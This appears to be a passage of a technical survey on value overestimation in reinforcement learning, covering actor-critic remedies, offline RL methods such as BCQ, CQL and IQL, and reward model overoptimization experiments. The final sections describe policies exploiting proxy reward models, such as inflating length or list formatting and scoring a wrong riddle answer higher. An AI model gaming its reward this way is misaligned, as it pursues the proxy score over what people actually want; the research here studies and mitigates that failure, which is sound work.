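Besides being biased by taking a maximum, a critic can overfit, predicting its stored experience well but new experience badly. It can also lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, or its values can diverge, growing far beyond any possible return. These three problems have become more of a concern as researchers have tried to train agents on less experience by raising the replay ratio, the number of updates per step.

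Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, compared remedies for these problems by adding them to soft actor-critic (SAC), a method similar to TD3 that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. They tested three remedies for overestimation, three general ways of regularizing a network and three remedies for lost plasticity. Each learner used one or none from each group, and they ran all 64 combinations on 14 simulated tasks at two replay ratios, with ten seeds each. Because they tested each remedy with every combination of options from the other two groups, its average effect did not depend on a single choice of settings.

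Remedies designed for overestimation helped least, and adding one to a learner that already had another kind of remedy often lowered the score. Taking the minimum of two critics helped in walking and running tasks but did considerable harm in tasks where a robot arm handles objects. At a high replay ratio, the most reliable remedy was to reset the networks to random weights from time to time while keeping the stored experience. Layer normalization, which rescales the activity within a layer of the network, was essential for teaching a simulated dog to walk and run but worked badly on the robot-arm tasks.

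Overestimation may still matter. Nauman and colleagues measured it by comparing the critic's estimates with returns from five fresh continuations, and found that layer normalization reduced it more than methods designed to do so. Across all runs, overestimation was the measure most consistently associated with lower returns. On the dog tasks, however, the size of the critic's gradients was a better predictor, even though overestimation was higher there than anywhere else. The researchers suggest that overestimation predicts returns well only once more basic training problems are under control.

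The correlation does not establish causation, because the runs differed in task, remedy and replay ratio. The experiment does show that layer normalization reduces overestimation and improves some policies. But layer normalization also smooths training in other ways, so the improvement may not come from the reduced overestimation.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at how SAC can lose its ability to learn after many updates on a small amount of early data. Earlier researchers had found this failure and blamed overfitting. Hussing and colleagues repeated their test on a task where a robot finger spins an object. They collected 1,000 random steps, made up to 100,000 updates without new data, and then let training continue normally.

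The more updates the learner made at the start, the larger its value estimates became and the worse it performed afterward. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so correct values cannot be much above 100. The estimates rose far beyond that, even for actions in the data, where overfitting should have made the critic accurate. The learner could recover in many cases, but only after a long time unlearning the inflated values.

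Two changes to the test helped locate the cause. The first, keeping the actor close to the stored actions, made the divergence much smaller, which suggests that overestimated values for unfamiliar actions triggered it. Hussing and colleagues think that momentum in the optimizer, which carries past gradients into later updates, then amplified the error. The second change, scaling the output of the critic's last hidden layer to length 1, stopped the divergence, and the learner made progress as soon as new data arrived. SAC already takes the minimum of two critics, but this was not enough on its own to prevent the divergence.

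The same failure occurred in ordinary training. With 32 updates per step on a humanoid running task, the values diverged at unpredictable times, not just early on. Across 15 tasks, the scaled critic performed about as well with 8 updates per step as periodic resets did with 32. On the dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than random actions, while the scaled critic learned well with a single update per step. The scaled critic did slightly worse with 32 updates than with 8, and resetting the actor recovered much of the loss, so some of the remaining problem lay outside the critic.

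With the divergence under control, Hussing and colleagues also tested whether the learner still needed a second critic. On a hopping task, a single critic did better than the minimum of two, probably because the minimum was too pessimistic. On some other tasks, training with one critic was unstable. They conclude that bias from taking a maximum and divergence from the optimizer are probably separate problems, and that a learner may need protection against both. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) reports that SAC training at high replay ratios can recover when the critic's internal features lose their variety, but not when its values keep growing.

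Much of the disagreement is therefore about what causes inflated values, not whether they do harm. Upward divergence is overestimation whatever its cause, but the cause matters for choosing a remedy. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates corrects for noise between them and can fail when both diverge upward together.

### Remedies that change several things at once

Many newer methods combine several changes, which makes it hard to tell which one improved performance. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) replaces the usual two critics with one that predicts a distribution of returns, makes both the actor and the critic more pessimistic when that distribution is wide, and adds dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Training needs dropout in the critic to converge, and dropout in the actor mostly improves performance. If the full method beats TD3, the higher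 score cannot be attributed to lower overestimation alone.

The effect of even a small change can be unclear if the experimenters do not measure the bias. In *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, Soffair and Katz (2026) lower the critic's target further than TD3 does when the critics disagree. If two critics give 10 and 14, TD3 uses 10, and their best setting uses 9.6. They also train the actor on all the critics instead of one. On six simulated robot tasks, average returns were 18.5 percent higher than with TD3 and 18.8 percent higher than with SAC, but only the gain over SAC was statistically significant in their test.

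Soffair and Katz report returns and the disagreement between critics, but not the gap between predicted and obtained return. Lower disagreement does not imply lower bias, since two critics can give similar estimates that are far too high. The largest gain over TD3 was on Ant, where the average return rose from about 3,800 to 6,400. Saglam and colleagues found that TD3 increasingly underestimated values on Ant. If the same was true in these runs, a lower target would have made the average bias worse, and the improvement must have come from something else.

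Testing one component at a time does not fully isolate the effect of bias, because a single component can affect bias, noise and exploration together. Bias is more likely to be the cause when unrelated changes all reduce it and all improve the policy. Double DQN on Asterix and taking the minimum of value estimates on Ant fit that pattern, but using separate replay buffers on Atari does not.

Part of the mismatch may come from how these experiments measure bias. They average it over states and actions that the policy visits or would choose, but the harm comes from local differences in overestimation, as *ADDQ* (2025) also stresses. A remedy could bring the average close to zero and still leave a bad action overrated relative to a good one. To detect this, an experimenter would also have to try the actions the policy rejected and measure the returns that follow.

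## Experiments on fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from recorded experience, such as a robot's logs. Developers use it where trial and error would be slow, expensive or dangerous. But during training the policy never tries the actions that its critic overrates, so those errors go uncorrected.

### Values for actions nobody tried

Extrapolation error is error in the values of actions that are missing from the training data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) introduced the term in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and gave an example with two states, A and B. In A, moving right gives a reward of 1 and leads to B. In B, neither action gives a reward. Moving left leads back to A, and moving right leaves the agent in B. The dataset contains only the best policy's two actions, right in A and left in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, their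 correct values are 5.26 and 4.74.

Suppose the learner fills in a missing value using the nearest record of the same action. The only record of moving right comes from room A, so moving right in room B is also valued at 5.26. This is higher than the 4.74 for moving left, so the robot pushes against the wall forever, even though the critic has no error on the recorded actions.

The damage is greater if the invented value is also used in the targets, as it is in Q-learning. The value $q$ of moving right in room A then has the target $1 + 0.9q$, so $q$ settles at 10 instead of 5.26. If a network extrapolates a value for moving right in B that is 20 percent higher than the value for moving right in A, the target becomes $1 + 1.08q$ and the values grow without limit.

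To test whether real networks fail this way, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG agents on other agents' experience with the simulated Hopper robot, using five random seeds. One dataset held a million steps from the whole training run of an agent that explored with a lot of noise, and another held a million steps from a trained expert. In the third experiment, a second agent trained at the same time as the agent collecting the data, and both learned from the same growing dataset.

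Agents that learned from another agent's data always did much worse than the agent that had collected it. When trained on expert data, the learner soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The agent that did not collect the data still did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the collecting agent's stayed stable. Only the collecting agent's choices produced new data, so only its mistakes could be corrected.

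This isolates the effect of missing feedback but doesn't identify the exact source of the error. Besides actions absent from the data, Fujimoto and colleagues list two sources: too few samples of what each action leads to, and training that concentrates on situations common in the data but rare for the new policy. Another of their results points to absent actions. On two small tasks, 5,000 random steps covered the possible actions well, and DDPG learned successfully without new data.

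More data of the same kind may not correct a critic's overestimates. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained SAC on expert data from the HalfCheetah robot. The policy's returns were negative while its critic predicted large positive ones, and enlarging the dataset did not close the gap. More data should reduce ordinary overfitting, but extra recordings of an expert contain little information about the actions the expert avoids, so the critic can still overestimate their value.

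### Keeping the policy near the data

One remedy is to keep the policy from choosing actions unlike those in the dataset. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions. In each state, this model generates 10 candidates, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. The critic's targets use the same kind of candidates, so they rarely include actions very different from the recorded ones.

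Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, for small problems without randomness, a lookup-table version of BCQ does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, starting from any recorded state. In their robot experiments, BCQ matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. It also did well when trained on 100,000 steps from an expert that acted randomly 30 percent of the time and noisily otherwise. Plain imitation and DDPG both did poorly on that data.

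With no permitted adjustment and a single candidate action, BCQ imitates the data, and it approaches Q-learning as the adjustment limit and the number of candidates increase. When Fujimoto and colleagues allowed larger adjustments on expert data, returns fell and the values became less stable. They also trained a policy to choose actions on which 4 or 10 critics agreed. This kept the values stable, but the policy still strayed from the expert's actions and did worse than BCQ, so stable values do not guarantee a good policy.

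A policy that stays close to the data may reproduce the data's faults. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found in 2019 that when a single policy had collected the data, existing batch methods failed to outperform it. Kumar and colleagues considered BCQ's constraint too strict. If the data come from nearly random behavior, a policy that has to match the frequencies of the recorded actions will also behave nearly randomly, even if the data contain enough information to find a good policy.

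Their alternative, BEAR, lets the policy choose freely among actions that the data policy takes with more than some minimum probability. It does this approximately, by penalizing a statistical distance between samples of the policy's actions and recorded ones. A bound on the long-run loss makes the trade-off explicit. For a set $\Pi$ of permitted policies, the average loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

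Here $C(\Pi)$ is a concentrability coefficient, $\bar\delta$ bounds the average Bellman error over the data for the worst permitted policy, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the most value a single step can lose because the best action is forbidden. Permitting more policies increases $C(\Pi)$ and reduces $\alpha(\Pi)$.

A much simpler method adds a behavior-cloning term, which penalizes the policy for differing from the recorded action. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this one change to TD3's policy update matched the best offline methods of the time. For example, if the critic's score rises by 1 per unit of change in the action, and the penalty is $\alpha$ times the squared distance from the recorded action, the policy moves by $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 1 unit for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.1 for $\alpha = 5$. The stronger penalty cuts the loss from 1 to 0.1 if the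 true slope is −1, but it cuts the gain by the same amount if the critic is right.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Another approach leaves the policy free but makes the critic pessimistic. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the critic's loss that pushes down the values of actions the policy favors and pushes up the values of recorded actions. With $\pi_D$ as the policy that produced the data and $y$ as the usual bootstrapped target, conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimizes

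$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}\Big[\big(\hat Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

averaged over the recorded states. For a lookup table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

If the data contain action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent, and the new policy reverses those proportions, one CQL update with $\alpha = 0.1$ raises A's estimated value by 0.09 and lowers B's by 0.80. The policy's average estimated value falls by 0.71. Kumar and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the policy's average value in each state, so individual actions that are common in the data can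 still be overrated. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

The penalty depends on how often an action occurs in the data, regardless of whether its value is wrong. If B is actually better than A by 0.5, the update in the example leaves B's estimated value 0.39 below A's. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose in mixtures of random and expert behavior. This fits the idea that CQL sticks too closely to common actions, but mixtures with more random data also contain a smaller share of expert data.

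### Learning values only from recorded actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking the critic about unfamiliar actions while it fits the values. The method, introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), replaces the maximum over all actions with an estimate of how good the better recorded actions are. It fits a state value $\hat V(s)$ to the values of recorded actions with a lopsided squared loss:

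$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{u<0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat V(s)$$

The loss weights errors by $\tau$ when $\hat V$ is too low for an action and by $1-\tau$ when it is too high. At $\tau = 0.5$, the fitted value is the average over recorded actions, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best recorded action. The critic then learns from the target $r + \gamma \hat V(s')$.

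If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 1 and half are worth 0, the fitted value is $\tau$. If only one action in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the fitted value is 0.21 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.5 at $\tau = 0.9$. IQL therefore undervalues states where good actions are rare in the data. Raising $\tau$ reduces this problem, but Rawat notes that the choice of $\tau$ must also allow for noise in finite samples, since an action can look best by luck.

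IQL still needs a separate step to turn its values into a policy. The original method imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. According to the account of IQL in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), offline learning can improve on the data without explicitly maximizing over unsupported actions. How much it improves also depends on the step that turns values into a policy.

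### Wrong values or poor use of them

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates three possible causes of a poor policy: wrong values, a poor method for extracting a policy from them, and the policy's failure to generalize to states outside the data.

The experiments used methods that finish training the values before training the policy, so the policy could not affect the values and each stage could use a different amount of data. If more data for the policy raises the score but more data for the values does not, the policy is more likely to be the bottleneck. The experiments covered every combination on eight simulated environments with eight seeds each, for a total of 15,488 runs.

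For the values, they used IQL and one of two methods that estimate how well the data-collecting policy does. SARSA bootstraps from the next recorded action, while contrastive RL (CRL) learns to predict which states will come later. They then compared three ways to extract a policy. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions with weights $e^{\alpha(\hat Q - \hat V)}$. DDPG+BC follows the critic's slope with a behavior-cloning term. The third method samples actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest value. These are some of the average scores over all combinations of dataset sizes:

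| Task | Values | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker, exploratory data | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Kitchen | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Kitchen | SARSA | 79 | 83 | 73 |
| Ant maze, many goals | IQL | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant maze, many goals | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Ant maze, single task | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Ant maze, single task | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

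On the walker, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score, while switching the value method hardly mattered. Both extraction methods started from the same learned values, so those values were good enough to produce a much better policy than AWR found. Across the study, DDPG+BC roughly matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 settings. The clearest exception to the general pattern is the single-task ant maze, which has long routes, rare rewards and poor data. Every extraction method failed there when it used SARSA's values.

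Park and colleagues give several reasons for AWR's weakness. AWR can only blend recorded actions, whereas DDPG+BC can move somewhat beyond them if the critic's gradient points that way. A few examples can also dominate AWR's training, since an action with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$. AWR overfitted badly on a small dataset. Because all its weights are positive, it can also make even bad recorded actions more likely.

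Comparing results across dataset sizes gives less direct evidence about the values. If training the value function on more data does not raise the policy's score, the values may already be good enough, or they may contain errors that more data does not remove. Comparing policies extracted from the same values avoids this ambiguity.

To study generalization, Park and colleagues trained IQL offline on six tasks and then continued training it on new experience, comparing its actions with an expert policy's throughout. In many tasks, the extra training brought its actions closer to the expert's in the states the policy itself visited, but hardly changed the difference on recorded states. The difference on visited states was the best predictor of performance. They conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can for recorded states. However, the error on those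 states could still be large even though it hardly changed, and IQL also kept updating its values during the extra training.

In a further experiment, Park and colleagues kept the learned values fixed and, at test time, shifted each action by a small step $\beta\,\nabla_a \hat Q(s,a)$ in the direction that raised the critic's score. This improved on ordinary IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Since the critic had not changed, its errors could not have been all that limited the original policy. Datasets from noisier experts, which covered more states but contained worse actions, also generally led to better policies. Park and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data with wide coverage and using DDPG+BC, whatever method is used to learn the values.

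### A billion transitions

A year later, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested whether enough data would let offline methods solve much harder tasks. The group generated up to a billion transitions for each of four tasks, 1,000 times as many as usual. A robot arm moves eight cubes in one task and solves a button puzzle in two others, and a humanoid walks through a giant maze in the fourth.

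Standard methods did not solve all the tasks even with a billion transitions, and none succeeded with eight cubes. Using networks with up to 591 million parameters improved results on some tasks but did not fully solve them. The same methods generally improved with more data on versions with two cubes or with fewer buttons, where the data came from the same kind of scripted behavior, so a faulty implementation or an unsuitable style of data probably does not explain the failures.

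Park and colleagues suspected the horizon, the number of steps needed to reach a goal. With one-step targets, small biases can add up over all of these steps. A multi-step target uses $n$ recorded rewards before it relies on the critic:

$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^n\,\max_{a'}\hat Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

The researchers tested this idea on an artificial task in which the correct values are known. The task, a combination lock, has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row, with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. The researchers trained one DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, then measured each network's TD error and its value error, the gap between its estimates and the correct values.

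The two critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic had much larger value errors. Its errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, as expected if biases accumulate. Its success rate also fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

Critics with similar TD errors can have very different value errors. Suppose two critics for a lock with 4,096 states miss every target by 0.01 in the same direction, so both have a TD error of 0.01. With one-step targets, about 4,096 of these errors add up at the first state, for a total of about 41, while with 64-step targets only 64 of them do, for a total of 0.64.

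If errors built up this evenly, neighboring states would stay in the right order. The real errors were less regular, and the falling success rate is the evidence that they did harm. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because each critic learned from its own dataset. Sixty-four-step targets need recordings of consecutive steps, but the one-step critic did even worse on those recordings than on its own data.

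On the robot tasks, the researchers compared SAC with a behavior-cloning term against the same method with multi-step targets. The success rates on the two puzzles, in percent, show the difference:

| Transitions | 20 buttons, one-step | 20 buttons, 25-step | 24 buttons, one-step | 25-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 million | 19 | 40 | 14 | 16 |
| 100 million | 19 | 71 | 14 | 21 |
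| 1 billion | 16 | 71 | 16 | 36 |

On the smaller puzzle, a thousand times more data made almost no difference with one-step targets. Multi-step targets failed on the smallest dataset but improved greatly with more data. In the humanoid maze with 10 million transitions, 50-step targets raised the success rate from 25 to 82 percent.

Less accumulated bias may explain these gains, but they may also have other causes. A multi-step target uses the critic's estimates for the policy's own, possibly unfamiliar, actions only once every 25 or 50 steps. The researchers also tuned the strength of the behavior-cloning term separately for each method, which left the multi-step version with a weaker constraint. However, multi-step targets undervalue a good action when mistakes follow it in the data, because they credit the action with whatever the recorded behavior did next.

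Multi-step targets did not help on the eight-cube task, where success stayed at zero. A two-level policy, with one level choosing intermediate goals and the other choosing actions to reach them, succeeded on that task 27 percent of the time with a billion transitions. It learned purely by imitation, without a value function, so wrong values cannot have been the whole problem. SHARSA, the paper's own method, combines a two-level policy with multi-step values. It solved the smaller puzzle 96 percent of the time but the eight-cube task only 21 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when trained on a tenth of the data.

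### How both studies can be right

The 2024 experiments used mostly shorter tasks, where the learned values often contained more useful information than the policy used. The 2025 experiments used much longer tasks and datasets 100 times as large. They also reduced the policy's difficulties by giving the learners precise descriptions of the goals, dropping some goals that required unusual generalization and, for some methods, using more flexible policies. Under these conditions, errors in the values became a major limit. The 2024 results on the single-task ant maze were early evidence of this, since the routes were long and performance depended strongly on the value method.

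In the puzzle experiments, longer targets revealed a problem with the learned values that changing only the amount of data would not have revealed. In the earlier data-size comparison, one-step learning barely improved between a million and a billion transitions, which alone could have suggested that the values were already good enough.

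## Experiments with a simulated human judge

Researchers can measure how well a simulated robot walks by running its policy and adding up the rewards. For a chatbot's answers, the true reward is human judgment, and asking people to compare thousands of answers at every stage of training would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

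### The gold reward model

The gold reward model stands in for the human judge. It scores pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score counts as preferred. The researchers train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels just as they would on human ones. They then optimize a policy against the proxy and track both scores. The optimization does not use the gold score, and the researchers can compute it for as many answers as they like. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as their gold reward model.

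All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. For the main comparison, each proxy learned from 90,000 labeled pairs, and the policy had 1.2 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score by best-of-n selection and by PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

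With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

### How far best-of-n moves a policy

To measure the amount of optimization, Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ answers must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the selected answers, which is $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

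The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. If a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing, so the divergence is zero for every $n$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) notes that the formula is in general an upper bound.

### The two curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit the gold score $R$ well:

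$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how soon it stops rising.

As an illustration, take $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n. With 16 candidates the divergence is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$, so $d = 1.35$ and the gold score is $1.35 \times (0.8 - 0.27) = 0.72$. Other points on the same curve are:

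| Candidates | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With these values, choosing among 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing among four.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve peaks at a divergence of 20, with a gold score of 0.90. The curve cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried alternatives without that defect, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

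Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new gold scores well. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and overoptimized more slowly per unit of divergence. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize, because a policy can change in ways that affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed change can affect both a lot.

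Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the policy moves toward answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are usually better in that data, for instance, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. Selecting on independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the proxy score, as in the earlier example with 16 answers. Heavy-tailed errors, however, could make the gains disappear.

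### Larger reward models, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted all the proxies, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies got larger. Small changes in $\beta$ matter a lot. In the illustration above, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the best gold score from 0.90 to 1.07.

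More data also helped, though the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimization. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

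The KL penalty raised the proxy score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, but not the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Faults of the judge itself

Because the gold score is the true reward by definition, these experiments can establish that optimizing an imperfect copy of a judge eventually lowers the judge's own score. They do not establish whether people would agree with the judge. One test prompt in Gao and colleagues' paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The experiment counts this wrong answer as an improvement because the judge scored it higher.

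*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward inherits a model's blind spots when that model's feedback replaces human feedback in training. In a gold-model experiment, the proxy may also share the gold model's blind spots, especially if both models come from the same family. The experiment can't detect the faults they share, so it can understate how much the policy would disappoint people.

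The labels are also unrealistically clean, because Gao and colleagues' simulated judge always picks the answer with the higher gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75 percent of the time.

### Ensembles of reward models

It is harder for a policy to exploit several reward models at once if they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same labels with different random seeds and compared three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

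Suppose four of the five models give an answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a second answer 1.5 points. Averaging the scores ranks the first answer higher, with a mean of 2 against 1.5. Taking the minimum score ranks the second answer higher, with 1.5 against 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also ranks the second answer higher, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 4, which reduces its result to 0. None of the three methods helps if all five models overrate an answer by the same amount.

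The experiment used openly available models, with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25 percent of the labels flipped, to imitate human disagreement. For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single proxy by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance prevented overoptimization up to 12,500 candidates, but taking the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

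In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single proxy, stopping overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. This supports the idea that a strong penalty alone works mainly by limiting how much the policy changes.

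The single proxies' test losses did not predict which of them would overoptimize. The one with the highest loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are about equally robust.

### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

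After optimization, the reward models disagreed much more. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate each other's winners. An ensemble is therefore more useful if its members differ in pretraining. In best-of-n selection on the summarization task, answers chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent for the average single model.

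Comparisons do not fix the absolute level of the scores for each prompt, so different members' scores may not be comparable. If one member scored every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulls the scores of the two answers in each comparison toward a sum of zero.

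Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared some errors. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data, where lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. In training for summary quality, summaries doubled in length. In training for factual accuracy, they got shorter and left out numbers. All the members of the ensemble scored these changes as improvements, so the errors could not be detected from disagreement among them.

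The choice of judge also affected the result. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, which they asked to choose the better answers. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 model's scores. This is direct evidence that a judge too similar to the proxy can underestimate overoptimization.

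*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains both findings mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and the trained policy converges to the one that is optimal for the average reward model. Adding members does not remove any bias in that average.

Full ensembles also take a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less, in which the members share one network except for their output layers, and the lowest of their scores is used. Because it matters that members are pretrained differently, sharing almost the whole network probably loses some of the benefit. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to avoid the ensemble by estimating the uncertainty of a single trained reward model.

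### Updating the reward model during training

Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy's answers change. Gao and colleagues used their curve to calculate the effect of collecting new labels and training a new reward model in each of $k$ equal rounds. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier illustration, covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gold score from 0.90 to 2.14. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail at some point, because it implies that adding rounds can raise the score without limit.

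In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) developed R2M, a method that updates the reward model without new labels. It uses the policy's hidden states, which are the activations in the policy network's last layer as it processes an answer. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and an output layer turns the result into a score.

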